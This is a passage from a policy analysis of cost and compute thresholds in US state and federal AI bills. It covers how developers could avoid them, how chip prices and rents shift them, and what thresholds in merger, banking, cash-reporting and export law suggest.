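| Choose a low price or a later start | Easy | No effect | A company can delay sales until January |
| Split one run into several | Possible, especially under the first RAISE Act | Possible unless the law adds the stages together | No effect |
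| Divide the work among companies | Little effect on a model's cost | Possible if each company counts only its own operations | Possible if no company controls another |
| Build on an existing model | Possible | Possible | No effect |
| Move computation outside the count | Possible | Possible, though EU law counts more of it | No effect |

### The price and the date

Of the three cloud prices in the earlier example, only the three-year commitment price puts the 10^26 run below $100 million. A developer that uses that price escapes both laws without changing its model. The words "reasonably assessed" would not have prevented this, because Cottier and colleagues used three-year prices in their cost study and a court would have struggled to call the same choice unreasonable. They would have ruled out cruder methods, such as using one provider's weekend discount as the market average.

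A developer can also stay under the threshold by waiting for the price of training to fall, but a delay of even two months could easily cost more than complying with the law.

The most effective rule was to use market prices instead of prices paid. A developer with its own cloud business could bill itself 50 cents an hour, which would put the run at $35 million on paper, but both laws would have used the market price.

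Market prices are useful only if people can find them. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform price schedules, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final text has no such rule. A state agency could have gone further and published one official price per operation, so that developers could not choose which price to use. But dividing $100 million by an official price gives a number of operations, so the dollar threshold would have become a compute threshold that changed whenever the agency updated the price.

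LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that unclear definitions lead some companies to comply when they don't have to, and others to break the law without meaning to.

### One run or several

SB 1047 would probably have counted further training of a model still below the threshold toward that threshold, but a developer could have argued otherwise in court. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, conclude that the bill would apparently not have counted it. On their reading, a developer could have paused training just short of 10^26 operations, resumed it on general data and called the second stage fine-tuning.

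The first RAISE Act had a larger gap because it counted only the cost of the "final training run". A developer could plan to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in two runs of 6 × 10^25 each. Under the H100 assumptions, training the whole model would cost $168 million, but each run would cost $84 million. If a court accepted them as separate runs, the model would fall below the cost threshold.

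SB 53 and later measures count subsequent training together with the original run, which closes this gap for a compute test. A cost test could use the same wording.

Pistillo and Villalobos worry that counting all fine-tuning would be impractical. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. For President Biden's executive order, they proposed counting fine-tuning only if it totaled more than 15% of the original training computation. They based this on published training experiments in which about 14.4% more computation reduced a model's prediction error by 2%, enough to distinguish a real improvement from chance. A developer could use the 15% allowance to extend a run from just under 10^26 to almost 1.15 × 10^26 operations. An allowance is less necessary under the state laws, because a company that modifies somebody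 else's model probably counts only its own computation.

If a test counts a company's total spending, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it doesn't matter where one training run ends and the next begins. ARI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover developers that have passed 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A developer could stay below the spending threshold by spreading $180 million evenly over two years. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window makes such delays much less attractive.

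### Partners, subsidiaries and buyers

Two companies could not have avoided SB 1047's threshold by splitting the training cost. If each paid $70 million towards a $140 million run, the model still cost $140 million. Under the first RAISE Act, a company also had to have spent more than $100 million itself to count as a large developer, and neither partner would have done so. But the act defined a "person" to include a joint venture or any "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could have treated the partners as one developer. AGORA's copy of SB 1047 has the same definition.

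This definition would probably have worked against companies with a joint contract. It would have been harder to use against an informal understanding, because the state would have needed evidence that the companies were cooperating. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose accounting rules for AI cost and computation that would treat formal partners as a single developer.

The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, keeps the definition of "person", which matters more there because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another continues training it with the same amount. If they planned this together, they count as one person and are over the threshold. If the second company downloaded the first one's published weights without any such plan, the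 finished model took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train, but it probably makes neither company a frontier developer.

A large company could avoid a revenue test by funding a laboratory it doesn't control, waiting for it to train a model and then buying the model. New York adds up the revenue of affiliates, which stops a company from using a subsidiary this way, but the laboratory isn't an affiliate. The laboratory has little revenue, at least until the sale, and the buyer hasn't trained the model. Neither has the heavier duties unless the state can show that they acted in concert.

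The first RAISE Act dealt with this better. If a developer sold all its rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, the buyer became the large developer, but a seller that kept some rights remained responsible. The amended act instead requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, but the small laboratory in the example never had to file one.

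The transfer rule could have failed if a company sold its model to an empty subsidiary, which would then have had the duties but no money to pay a fine. SB 1047 had a clause for this situation. It told courts to disregard corporate formalities and make affiliated companies jointly liable if two conditions were met:

- The companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability.
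- The structure would otherwise frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or a court order against the developer.

SB 1047's liability clause would have helped California collect from a parent company, though a parent could often have cited a tax or investment reason for its structure. The clause could not bring a company under the bill, and it hardly needed to, because coverage depended on the model. A similar clause would be more useful in a law with a revenue test, if it also applied to coverage. The RAISE bill introduced in the New York State Senate contained the same liability clause, but the version that passed did not.

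### Using an existing model

A developer can save computation by starting from an already trained model. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less training computation. At that rate, a model that would cost $168 million to train from scratch could cost $67 million. They caution that their savings estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

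The first RAISE Act's distillation clause covered only some of these methods, because it applied only when a larger model helped to train a smaller one of similar ability. In kickstarting, an existing model guides the early training of a new one, which can then surpass it. The clause didn't apply if the new model was the larger of the two. Developers can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the computation. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado adds pruning, which removes parts of a model, and quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely. Both shrink a model while keeping much of its ability.

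Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model. Applying the full tenfold adjustment would count a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations as 1.2 × 10^26. That would catch more attempts at avoidance, but also many ordinary models whose developers had saved much less.

### Computation outside the count

Developers can also use less computation to train a model and more when it answers questions. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer can usually make up for about 100 times less training computation, within limits. The developer then pays more for every answer, which would be ruinous for a popular chatbot but could be affordable for a laboratory that wants its model to solve a few hard research problems.

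A developer could also shift costs to synthetic data generation, which both cost tests probably leave out. The introductory notes to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, expressly include it in the training total.

Casper and colleagues would count the whole development project, which makes it harder for developers to leave work out of the total. They also want accounting rules that don't discourage developers from reducing risk. However, the US House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation towards the $1 billion threshold, so a company that had spent $990 million could avoid the heavier duties by postponing $20 million of safety tests. Excluding that work would remove the incentive, but developers could then try to label ordinary research as safety research.

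### What could a regulator see?

Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE bill required companies below the threshold, the ones most worth checking, to show the state their cost calculations. SB 1047's yearly audits applied only to developers of covered models, and only companies that already counted as large had to file RAISE's yearly cost report.

Casper and colleagues recommend itemized reports that an auditor can check. A reporting requirement would help against avoidance only if it started well below the main threshold. For example, a state could require a short cost statement for every training run that costs more than $50 million.

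Under SB 1047, the best outside evidence came from a rule for cloud companies. An operator of a large computing cluster had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, record how the customer paid and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request. *Training Compute Thresholds* supports this general approach, noting that cloud providers could verify how much computation a developer used without revealing the developer's technical secrets.

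The rule had two large gaps. First, it missed developers that used their own chips, because they had no cloud provider. Second, it counted a cluster only if its theoretical maximum speed was at least 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 101,000 H100 chips at their ordinary 16-bit speed. The 30,000-chip cluster in the first section would have fallen below this limit, although it could train a covered model. It would have reached the limit only if California used the chip's 8-bit speed with sparsity, which is four times as high.

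A regulator could combine several kinds of evidence. The table applies them to the 10^26 run on H100s.

| Evidence | What it could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | About 70 million GPU-hours | Market cost, from $98 million to $211 million at the example prices |
| Chip purchases | Whether the developer had the roughly 8,000 chips needed to finish within a year | Whether it used them for this run |
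| Electricity bills | About 70 gigawatt-hours, at one kilowatt per chip | How much went to other work; at 30% to 50% utilisation, the operation count could be 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26 |
| The model's test scores | A rough operation count | An average error of a factor of 2.2 in Epoch AI's check |
| Audited accounts | The company's revenue | How to count sales through partners |

Invoices and electricity bills are better evidence of how many chip-hours a developer used than of what the training cost or how many operations it took. If the law sets a price per chip-hour, the chip-hours are enough to calculate a dollar cost. Calculating the operations also requires the chips' utilisation, which usually comes from the developer's own logs. A cost test could therefore be easier to check than a compute test if the law sets a price, but otherwise it is at least as hard to check.

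Chip purchases are most useful for ruling out companies that could not have done the training run. A company with 2,000 H100s and no cloud contract would need about four years for it. A company with 50,000 could have finished in two months, but it might have used those chips all year to answer customers' questions.

Audited revenue is much firmer evidence than any of these, but it can still be ambiguous. If customers pay $600 million for a model through a cloud company that keeps a fifth, the developer's revenue could be counted as $600 million, which is above the $500 million threshold, or $480 million, which is below it. An auditor can settle that with one accounting rule. New York's disclosure statements also list the owners of at least 5% of a private developer, which helps the state find affiliates, but only after the developer has filed.

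Employees might be the best source of information, because somebody has to prepare the cost calculation. SB 1047 would have barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to report violations to the attorney general. The original RAISE bill would have protected employees who reported serious dangers, but the New York State Senate's text of the passed bill has no such clause.

### Has any developer done this?

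There appears to be no documented case of a developer training a model below a legal threshold to escape the law. In June 2025, before the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began, Yew and colleagues wrote that there was still little documentation of avoision under the Act. They supported their scenarios largely with examples from other areas of law.

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3's published cost of under $6 million as an example of how difficult cost accounting is. It isn't a case of avoidance, because DeepSeek openly listed what the figure left out and no dollar threshold was in force when it trained the model.

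The lack of avoidance cases is weak evidence that developers would not avoid a dollar threshold, because they have hardly had one to avoid. SB 1047 never became law, and the first RAISE Act's cost test was in force for about a week, if at all. The largest developers would also have had trouble getting under $100 million. Calculating the cost at a lower price would not be enough for a run like Grok 4's, which cost an estimated $490 million. Avoidance is more plausible for a smaller company whose run is already close to the threshold.

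Outsiders might not notice if a developer stopped training just below the threshold. In other fields, researchers can look for an unusual number of companies just below a legal limit. But if a developer stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, an estimate from test scores with a 2.2-fold error in either direction could put the model anywhere from about 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Even an accurate count would not show why the developer stopped there, since it might have run out of money, chips or useful data.

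## What do falling compute prices and inflation do to a fixed line?

A model can fall below a fixed dollar threshold without its developer doing anything. If the same training run costs $140 million one year and $95 million two years later, a law with a $100 million threshold would cover it at the earlier date but not the later one. Other changes bring more models above the threshold. People call changes in both directions "erosion", which is confusing because the word can mean that a law covers too little or too much.

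| Change | What it does to a fixed $100 million threshold | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Computing gets cheaper | $100 million buys a larger training run | Larger models escape |
| General prices rise | $100 million is worth less | Developers with smaller real budgets come in |
| Training methods improve | $100 million buys a more capable model, even with the same number of operations | More capable models escape |
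| AI budgets grow | More training runs cost over $100 million | More models come in |

### The limit in operations

Because a new model had to meet both tests under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, the higher of the two set the effective limit:

effective limit = the larger of 10^26 and (dollar threshold × operations per dollar)

In the H100 example, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so $100 million buys about 7.1 × 10^25. The compute threshold is higher and sets the limit. Now suppose that the number of operations a dollar buys rises 30% a year, the rate in the title of Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*. After t years, $100 million buys:

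7.1 × 10^25 × 1.3^t operations

The amount of compute that the cost floor buys reaches 10^26 operations after about 1.3 years, when 1.3^t equals 1.4. From then on, the cost floor sets the limit, which rises 30% a year. After five years, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, and a run of 10^26 operations costs only $38 million.

SB 1047's adjustment for consumer prices would have made the amount of computing allowed under its dollar threshold grow faster. With 3% inflation, the $100 million threshold would rise to $116 million after five years and buy about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. Combined with 30% annual growth in computing per dollar, that inflation rate would raise the number of operations allowed by almost 34% a year (1.30 × 1.03 = 1.339). The adjustment would let developers spend more on computing before the law covered them, even though computing had become cheaper. To hold the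 limit at 10^26 operations, the legislature would have had to cut the dollar figure by about 23% a year once the dollar and compute thresholds met.

If the threshold is not indexed, the formula needs no separate term for inflation, because the market price of computing already reflects it. Inflation's effect on the threshold's real value is also fairly small. Five years at 3% would reduce $100 million to about $86 million in today's money.

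Better training methods have a much larger effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example about danger, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. After five years, a model at the limit of 2.6 × 10^26 operations would match one trained today with about 8.5 × 10^27, or 85 times the compute threshold. Better methods account for a factor of 32 and the cost floor for only 2.6, so a law with a compute threshold and no cost floor would still have most of the problem.

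Halving may even be an underestimate. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for federal approval of frontier models, describes methods as improving about as fast as training computation was growing, which was more than fourfold a year.

Growing budgets have the opposite effect. *Certified Safe* also reports that investment in training frontier models had doubled every nine months. At that pace, a leading run that costs $140 million today would cost about $14 billion in five years, and a model just under the $100 million floor would have less than 1% of the leader's budget. Falling chip prices don't change this comparison because they benefit both developers. The model under the floor would be far behind the leaders but far more capable than anything the drafters had in mind when they chose the figure.

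Cheaper chips don't raise the thresholds in revenue and spending tests, but growth and inflation push more companies over them. If a laboratory spends $600 million over 36 months and its spending grows 30% a year, it reaches the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold in about two years. If its spending grew only with 3% inflation, it would take 17 years.

### What chips have cost

The 30% assumption is low for recent chip purchases. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year with prices adjusted for inflation and 45% a year without the adjustment. In an earlier Epoch AI study, performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 to 2.5 years, which is growth of roughly 32% to 40% a year.

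In the model, the number of operations covered by a fixed dollar threshold grows at the 45% rate. For a threshold indexed to consumer prices, it grows at the 49% rate. The table shows the effective limit in units of 10^26 operations, starting from the same $140 million run.

| Years | 30% a year, fixed figure | 30% a year, indexed for 3% inflation | 45% a year, fixed figure | 49% a year, indexed figure |
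|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Epoch AI's range for the inflation-adjusted rate is 36% to 66%, so the indexed limit after five years would be between 3.3 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^26.

The gains are also uneven, which smooth growth rates don't show. Performance per dollar improved only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. A legislature that measured the trend in early 2024 would have concluded that it had plenty of time before it needed to adjust a fixed threshold.

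Epoch AI's measure also leaves out the savings from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so the switch shows no gain, even though $100 million would then buy about twice as many of the operations that SB 1047 counted.

Spending on AI chips grew even faster than performance per dollar. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. These totals include chips used to answer customers' questions, so they don't measure how fast spending on a single training run grew. Still, the number of developers who can afford a $100 million run is probably rising each year.

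### Rents went up instead

However, SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act used cloud prices, which rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from early that year, puts the increase in H100 rental prices at 40% and attributes it to a rush for chips after demand for AI models jumped.

Rents kept rising into the autumn. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that renting an H100 on the trading platform Ornn cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. Companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips had apparently turned to the four-year-old H100. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* gives figures from the data company Silicon Data for the B200, a Blackwell chip. Between May and November, its rent rose 28% on the spot market, 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts.

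The table shows what a 10^26 run in 16-bit numbers would cost at the September prices and 40% utilisation, assuming a B200 does about 2.3 times as much work per hour as an H100.

| Chip | Hourly rent | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, earlier example | $2.00 | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| H100, August 2026 | $2.69 | $189 million | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| H100, September 2026 | $3.28 | $230 million | 4.3 × 10^25 |
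| B200, September 2026 | $6.75 | About $210 million | 4.8 × 10^25 |

The newer chip was only about a tenth cheaper to rent per operation, even though it was much better value to buy. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's purchase price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Rents depend on how many chips are available as well as on what they cost to make, and in a shortage the owners can keep most of the benefit of better hardware. For a developer that bought its chips in 2024, the cost of its next training run, as calculated under the law, would have gone up in 2026 even though it paid nothing more for the chips.

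Posted prices moved in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks 17 chip models across 75 providers. The median on-demand price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Each median covers whatever providers listed that month, so some of the rise in the newest group could come from expensive B200s and B300s joining the list.

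At September's prices, the $100 million floor has no effect on SB 1047's test for new models, because that sum buys less than half of 10^26 operations. If prices fall far enough that it buys more than 10^26, further drops will keep raising the effective limit. Later price increases can bring the limit back down, but no lower than 10^26.

A dollar threshold with no operation count beside it covers smaller models when compute prices rise. The first RAISE Act's $5 million threshold for distilled models corresponds to 3.6 × 10^24 operations at $2 an hour but only 2.2 × 10^24 at $3.28, so a chip shortage would have brought smaller distilled models under the act. SB 1047's 10% limit on fines for a first violation would also have risen, from $19 million at August's price to $23 million at September's for a run of 10^26 operations.

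Chip rents may have started falling by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. If H100 rents fell by the same proportion from their September level, a 10^26 run would still cost about $163 million. The floor would not exempt any 16-bit run above the compute threshold until H100 rents had fallen 57% from that level, to $1.42 an hour.

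That could happen within a few years if supply keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

### How the old forecasts did

In June 2024, Mowshowitz thought the price of 10^26 operations would probably fall below $100 million that year. He cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of $70 million, or $110 million on Nvidia's older A100 chips. Clark expected the next generation of chips to make training much cheaper still. On the $70 million estimate, the floor already exempted some models above the compute threshold when Wiener added it.

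The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit numbers could explain the whole difference between Clark's lower estimate and the $140 million in the H100 example, so two careful people could have disagreed about whether the floor mattered in 2024.

The forecast came closest to being right in mid-2025, when a 10^26 run at Grok 4's estimated price would have cost just under $100 million. Rents then rose, and at Ornn's September 2026 price the run costs about $115 million even with 8-bit numbers throughout, compared with $94 million at the August price. The cost did not fall steadily below $100 million and stay there, at least through 2026, but a developer with a good contract could well have been under the floor for much of that time.

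*Certified Safe* forecast that, if trends held, a developer would spend $1 billion on training a single model by 2027. Grok 4's training cost in July 2025 was an estimated $490 million, about half that amount. One more doubling in nine months would have brought spending close to $1 billion by April 2026, but nobody outside the companies can say whether that happened.

The price of a fixed level of ability matters more for safety. The cost of matching a 2024 model that took 10^26 operations and $140 million would have to fall by a factor of about 3.4 every year to reach $1 million in 2028. If each dollar bought 45% more computation every year, better training methods would still have to cut the computation needed by about 58% a year. The table shows what happens if methods improve a little more slowly or a good deal faster.

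| Yearly fall in computation needed | Cost in 2028 if operations per dollar rise 45% a year | Cost in 2028 if computing costs the same as in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | $2 million | $9 million |
| Three-quarters | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |

A cost of $1 million by 2028 is therefore an aggressive but not absurd projection. The rise in rents has made it less likely, since more of the cost reduction would now have to come from better methods. The exact figure hardly matters for the law, because even $9 million is less than a tenth of SB 1047's floor, and the model would also be well below 10^26 operations.

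### Ways to correct the drift

Lawmakers can adjust a threshold by formula, tie it to the largest models, or have someone review it. Each approach corrects for only some of the four changes.

| Remedy | Changing compute prices | Better training methods | Growing budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-price index | Adds to the drift when computing gets cheaper | No correction | Offsets a little of the growth |
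| Compute-price index | Corrects | No correction | No correction |
| Threshold relative to the largest models | Corrects for the number of models covered, not for their ability | Misses ever more capable models | Corrects for the number of models covered |
| Scheduled review | Depends on who can act | Depends on who can act | Depends on who can act |
| Agency power in both directions | Can correct | Can correct | Can correct |

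**A compute-price index** would lower the dollar threshold when computing gets cheaper and raise it when computing gets more expensive. Until recently there was no obvious index to use. According to 吳's *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (2026), the financial data company S&P Global began publishing 16 daily price assessments on 1 December 2026. They cover four Nvidia chips, either on demand or on terms that let the provider interrupt the work, with prices in dollars per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. Cloud companies, their customers and traders still have to adopt them.

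Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that chip rents rose in 2026 while the price of using AI models plunged, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war. A legislature that had tied its training threshold to token prices would have lowered it just as training became more expensive.

To turn GPU-hour prices into a price per operation, a law also has to specify the chip, its utilisation and the number format. A price index can also jump when its mix of providers changes. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average designed to resist such jumps. It combines prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices. A legislature could reduce the noise further by using a yearly average, so that a month like August 2026 would not move the threshold by a fifth.

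But indexing a dollar threshold perfectly to compute prices would defeat its purpose. The figure in the H100 example would always buy 7.1 × 10^25 operations, so any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would cost more than that figure, and the threshold would never exempt anyone. Lawmakers could get the same result by leaving the dollar figure out. The new indexes would be more useful for settling which market price a developer has to use.

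A relative threshold might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest one. Like Hooker's yearly ranking, this keeps the number of covered models manageable but can miss dangerous ones. If the largest training budgets double every nine months and a dollar buys 45% more operations each year, the threshold also rises about 3.7-fold a year, far faster than SB 1047's floor would have risen.

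Developers also would not know where the threshold was. A tenth of Grok 4's computation is about 5 × 10^25 operations. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run a year after its release, so the threshold would not have moved in that time. Either nobody had trained a larger model or nobody had disclosed one. The law would need to have each leading developer report confidentially to an agency, which would then announce the resulting figure.

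**Scheduled reviews** are simple to write into a law, and both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act include them. They are frequent enough for the slower trends. At the rates in the model, where a cost floor sets the limit, that limit rises by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 between reviews two years apart. This is tolerable because the limit is only a rough guide to danger. The follow-up to a review matters more than its timing, since California's department can only recommend a change.

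An agency with the power to raise or lower the threshold could respond to all four changes. The FRONTIER Act allows its figures only to be raised, which suits the $1 billion spending threshold better than the 10^26 threshold.

Startups could fairly object that, if an agency had both powers, they might raise money for a training run under one threshold and finish it under another. Writing a minimum threshold into the law would help, as would a rule that each run is judged by the threshold in force on the day it started. The minimum should be set in operations, because a fixed dollar amount buys more of them as computing gets cheaper.

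## What do size thresholds in other laws show?

Lawmakers have set size thresholds for mergers, cash deposits, banks, employers and computer exports, some of them more than fifty years ago. In these laws, they have tried most of the remedies proposed for a drifting AI threshold.

| Threshold | First figure | Later figure | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger notification (US) | $50 million, from 2001 | $133.9 million in 2026 | Every year, with national output |
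| Cash reports (US) | $10,000 in 1972 | Still $10,000 in September 2026 | Treasury can change it by regulation |
| Stricter rules for large banks (US) | $50 billion in 2010 | $250 billion in 2018 | Congress must act, but the central bank can apply some rules from $100 billion |
| Computer exports (US) | 2,000 million operations a second in 1996 | 190,000 million in 2002 | The President could raise it after reporting to Congress |
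| Workplace duties (France) | 50 employees | 50 employees | Parliament must act |

### Mergers and national output

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US antitrust authorities of mergers above a certain size and wait before completing them. Before the Act, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, rivals merged quietly and hoped officials would find out too late to separate them. Like a threshold in an AI law, the size threshold for mergers has to pick out cases before anyone knows whether they are harmful.

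An amendment that took effect in 2001 raised the minimum deal size from $15 million to $50 million, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. It also required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to revise the figure every year in line with gross national product, the total output of a country's residents and companies. The FTC has no discretion over the result. The 2026 figure is $133.9 million, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act*. It replaced the previous figure of $126.4 million for deals closing from 17 February, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026).

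The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the threshold in force at closing applies. Two companies with a $130 million deal could therefore have avoided notification by closing in late February instead of January.

The same act adjusts its filing fees by consumer prices, so the two indexes can be compared directly. Since the base year, which ended in September 2022, the deal size at which the highest fee applies has risen 17.4%, from $5 billion to $5.869 billion. The fee itself has risen 9.3%, from $2.25 million to $2.46 million. If both indexes kept rising at those rates for five years, a $100 million threshold would become about $131 million under the first index and $116 million under consumer prices.

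Merger law also combines thresholds for the size of the deal and the size of the companies. In general, a deal between $133.9 million and $535.5 million requires notification only if one side has at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other has at least $26.8 million. Deals above $535.5 million generally require notification regardless of the companies' size.

An AI law could copy this structure. It might apply the heavier duties to every developer of a model trained with more than 10^27 operations, but to developers of models between 10^26 and 10^27 only if they have high revenue. The heavier duties would then cover a well-funded laboratory with no customers once its models exceeded 10^27 operations, but not low-revenue startups with smaller models.

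### Fifty years at $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury chose that figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With adjustment, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

The number of reports grew from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023, partly because of inflation and partly because software became better at finding related transactions that add up to more than $10,000. In 2023, law enforcement agencies looked at less than 3% of the reports filed over the previous ten years. A threshold of $20,000 would have cut that year's filings by 65%, and one that had kept up with inflation would have cut them by at least 90%.

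Banks and officials disagree about what the surplus costs. GAO calculated from a Treasury estimate that each report costs about $3.40 to file, while some banks put the cost at $10 to $81. For 20.9 million reports, the total would be $71 million a year at GAO's figure and as much as $1.7 billion at the banks' highest.

The Treasury had set the threshold by regulation, so it could change the figure without Congress. It considered raising it in 2004 and 2019 but left it unchanged both times. A law that took effect in 2021 required the Treasury to review the threshold and report by January 2022. In December 2024, the Treasury bureau in charge was still promising to address GAO's recommendations as part of its required reviews.

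One reason for the delay may be that the people who use the data don't want to lose any of it. An estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime. Agencies look at a larger share of the high-value reports, but there are so many small ones that most of the reports they look at are for $20,000 or less. An AI regulator that had received reports from small developers for ten years might be just as reluctant to give them up.

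In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise the threshold (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September, the Treasury was considering an increase that would also take into account how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

A bill before the US Congress would raise the figure to $30,000 and adjust it for consumer prices every five years, rounded to the nearest $500. With 3% annual inflation, it would rise to $35,000 at the first adjustment. Banks would have fewer new figures to learn than with yearly adjustments like SB 1047's, and the threshold would lose little accuracy between adjustments when inflation is low.

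### Banks and the $250 billion threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets and did not index that threshold to inflation. In May 2018, Congress raised it to $250 billion, far more than eight years of inflation would justify. Supporters of the change argued that the old threshold had covered regional banks whose failure would not endanger the financial system.

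Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 tested that argument. The bank had a little over $200 billion in assets, and the US government guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading. In its review the following month, the Federal Reserve mainly blamed the bank's managers, but also found that the lighter rules adopted after 2018 had hindered supervision.

The 2018 law let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion in assets, and the Fed applied some. But it measured a bank's size by its average assets over four quarters, then gave the bank time to comply. Averaging normally keeps one unusual quarter from changing a bank's category, but it mostly delayed the rules for Silicon Valley Bank, which roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. The bank's first official stress test was not due until 2024.

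AI developers can grow even faster. The FRONTIER Act would add up spending over a 36-month window, which would delay its duties less than averaging the spending would.

### The export limit on computers

Export controls are the nearest precedent for a compute threshold. In the 1990s, the United States limited exports of powerful computers that a foreign military might use for purposes such as designing weapons. It measured a computer's performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1996, a seller needed a license to supply a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in a group of countries that included China and Russia.

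Ordinary computers soon approached the limit. The government raised it to 6,500, 12,500, 28,000 and 85,000, and in January 2002 President George W. Bush announced a limit of 190,000. The limit had grown 95-fold in six years, slightly more than doubling each year on average.

Congress had slowed the process in 1997 by requiring the President to report on each increase and then wait 180 days, the same period as in the FRONTIER Act. At that pace of increase, the right figure would have risen by almost half during the wait. (Congress later cut it to 60 days.)

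Changing the number eventually wasn't enough, because buyers could connect many small computers to do the work of one large machine, and the old measure handled this badly. In 2006 regulators replaced that measure with a different performance formula. An AI law may also need to let the agency change what it counts, because adjusting the 10^26 figure won't help much if developers move most of their computation from training to answering questions.

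Regulators had grounds to raise the export limit as computers above it became common, because a license requirement does little good once a buyer can get the same computer elsewhere. But a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a hundred companies can build one. So although the export limit shows how quickly a technical threshold can become impractical, it isn't evidence that raising an AI threshold would be safe.

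### Do companies stay below the threshold?

Many companies near a threshold are there by chance, so researchers need to estimate how many would be there without the law. The best-known study comes from France, where a company with 50 employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties.

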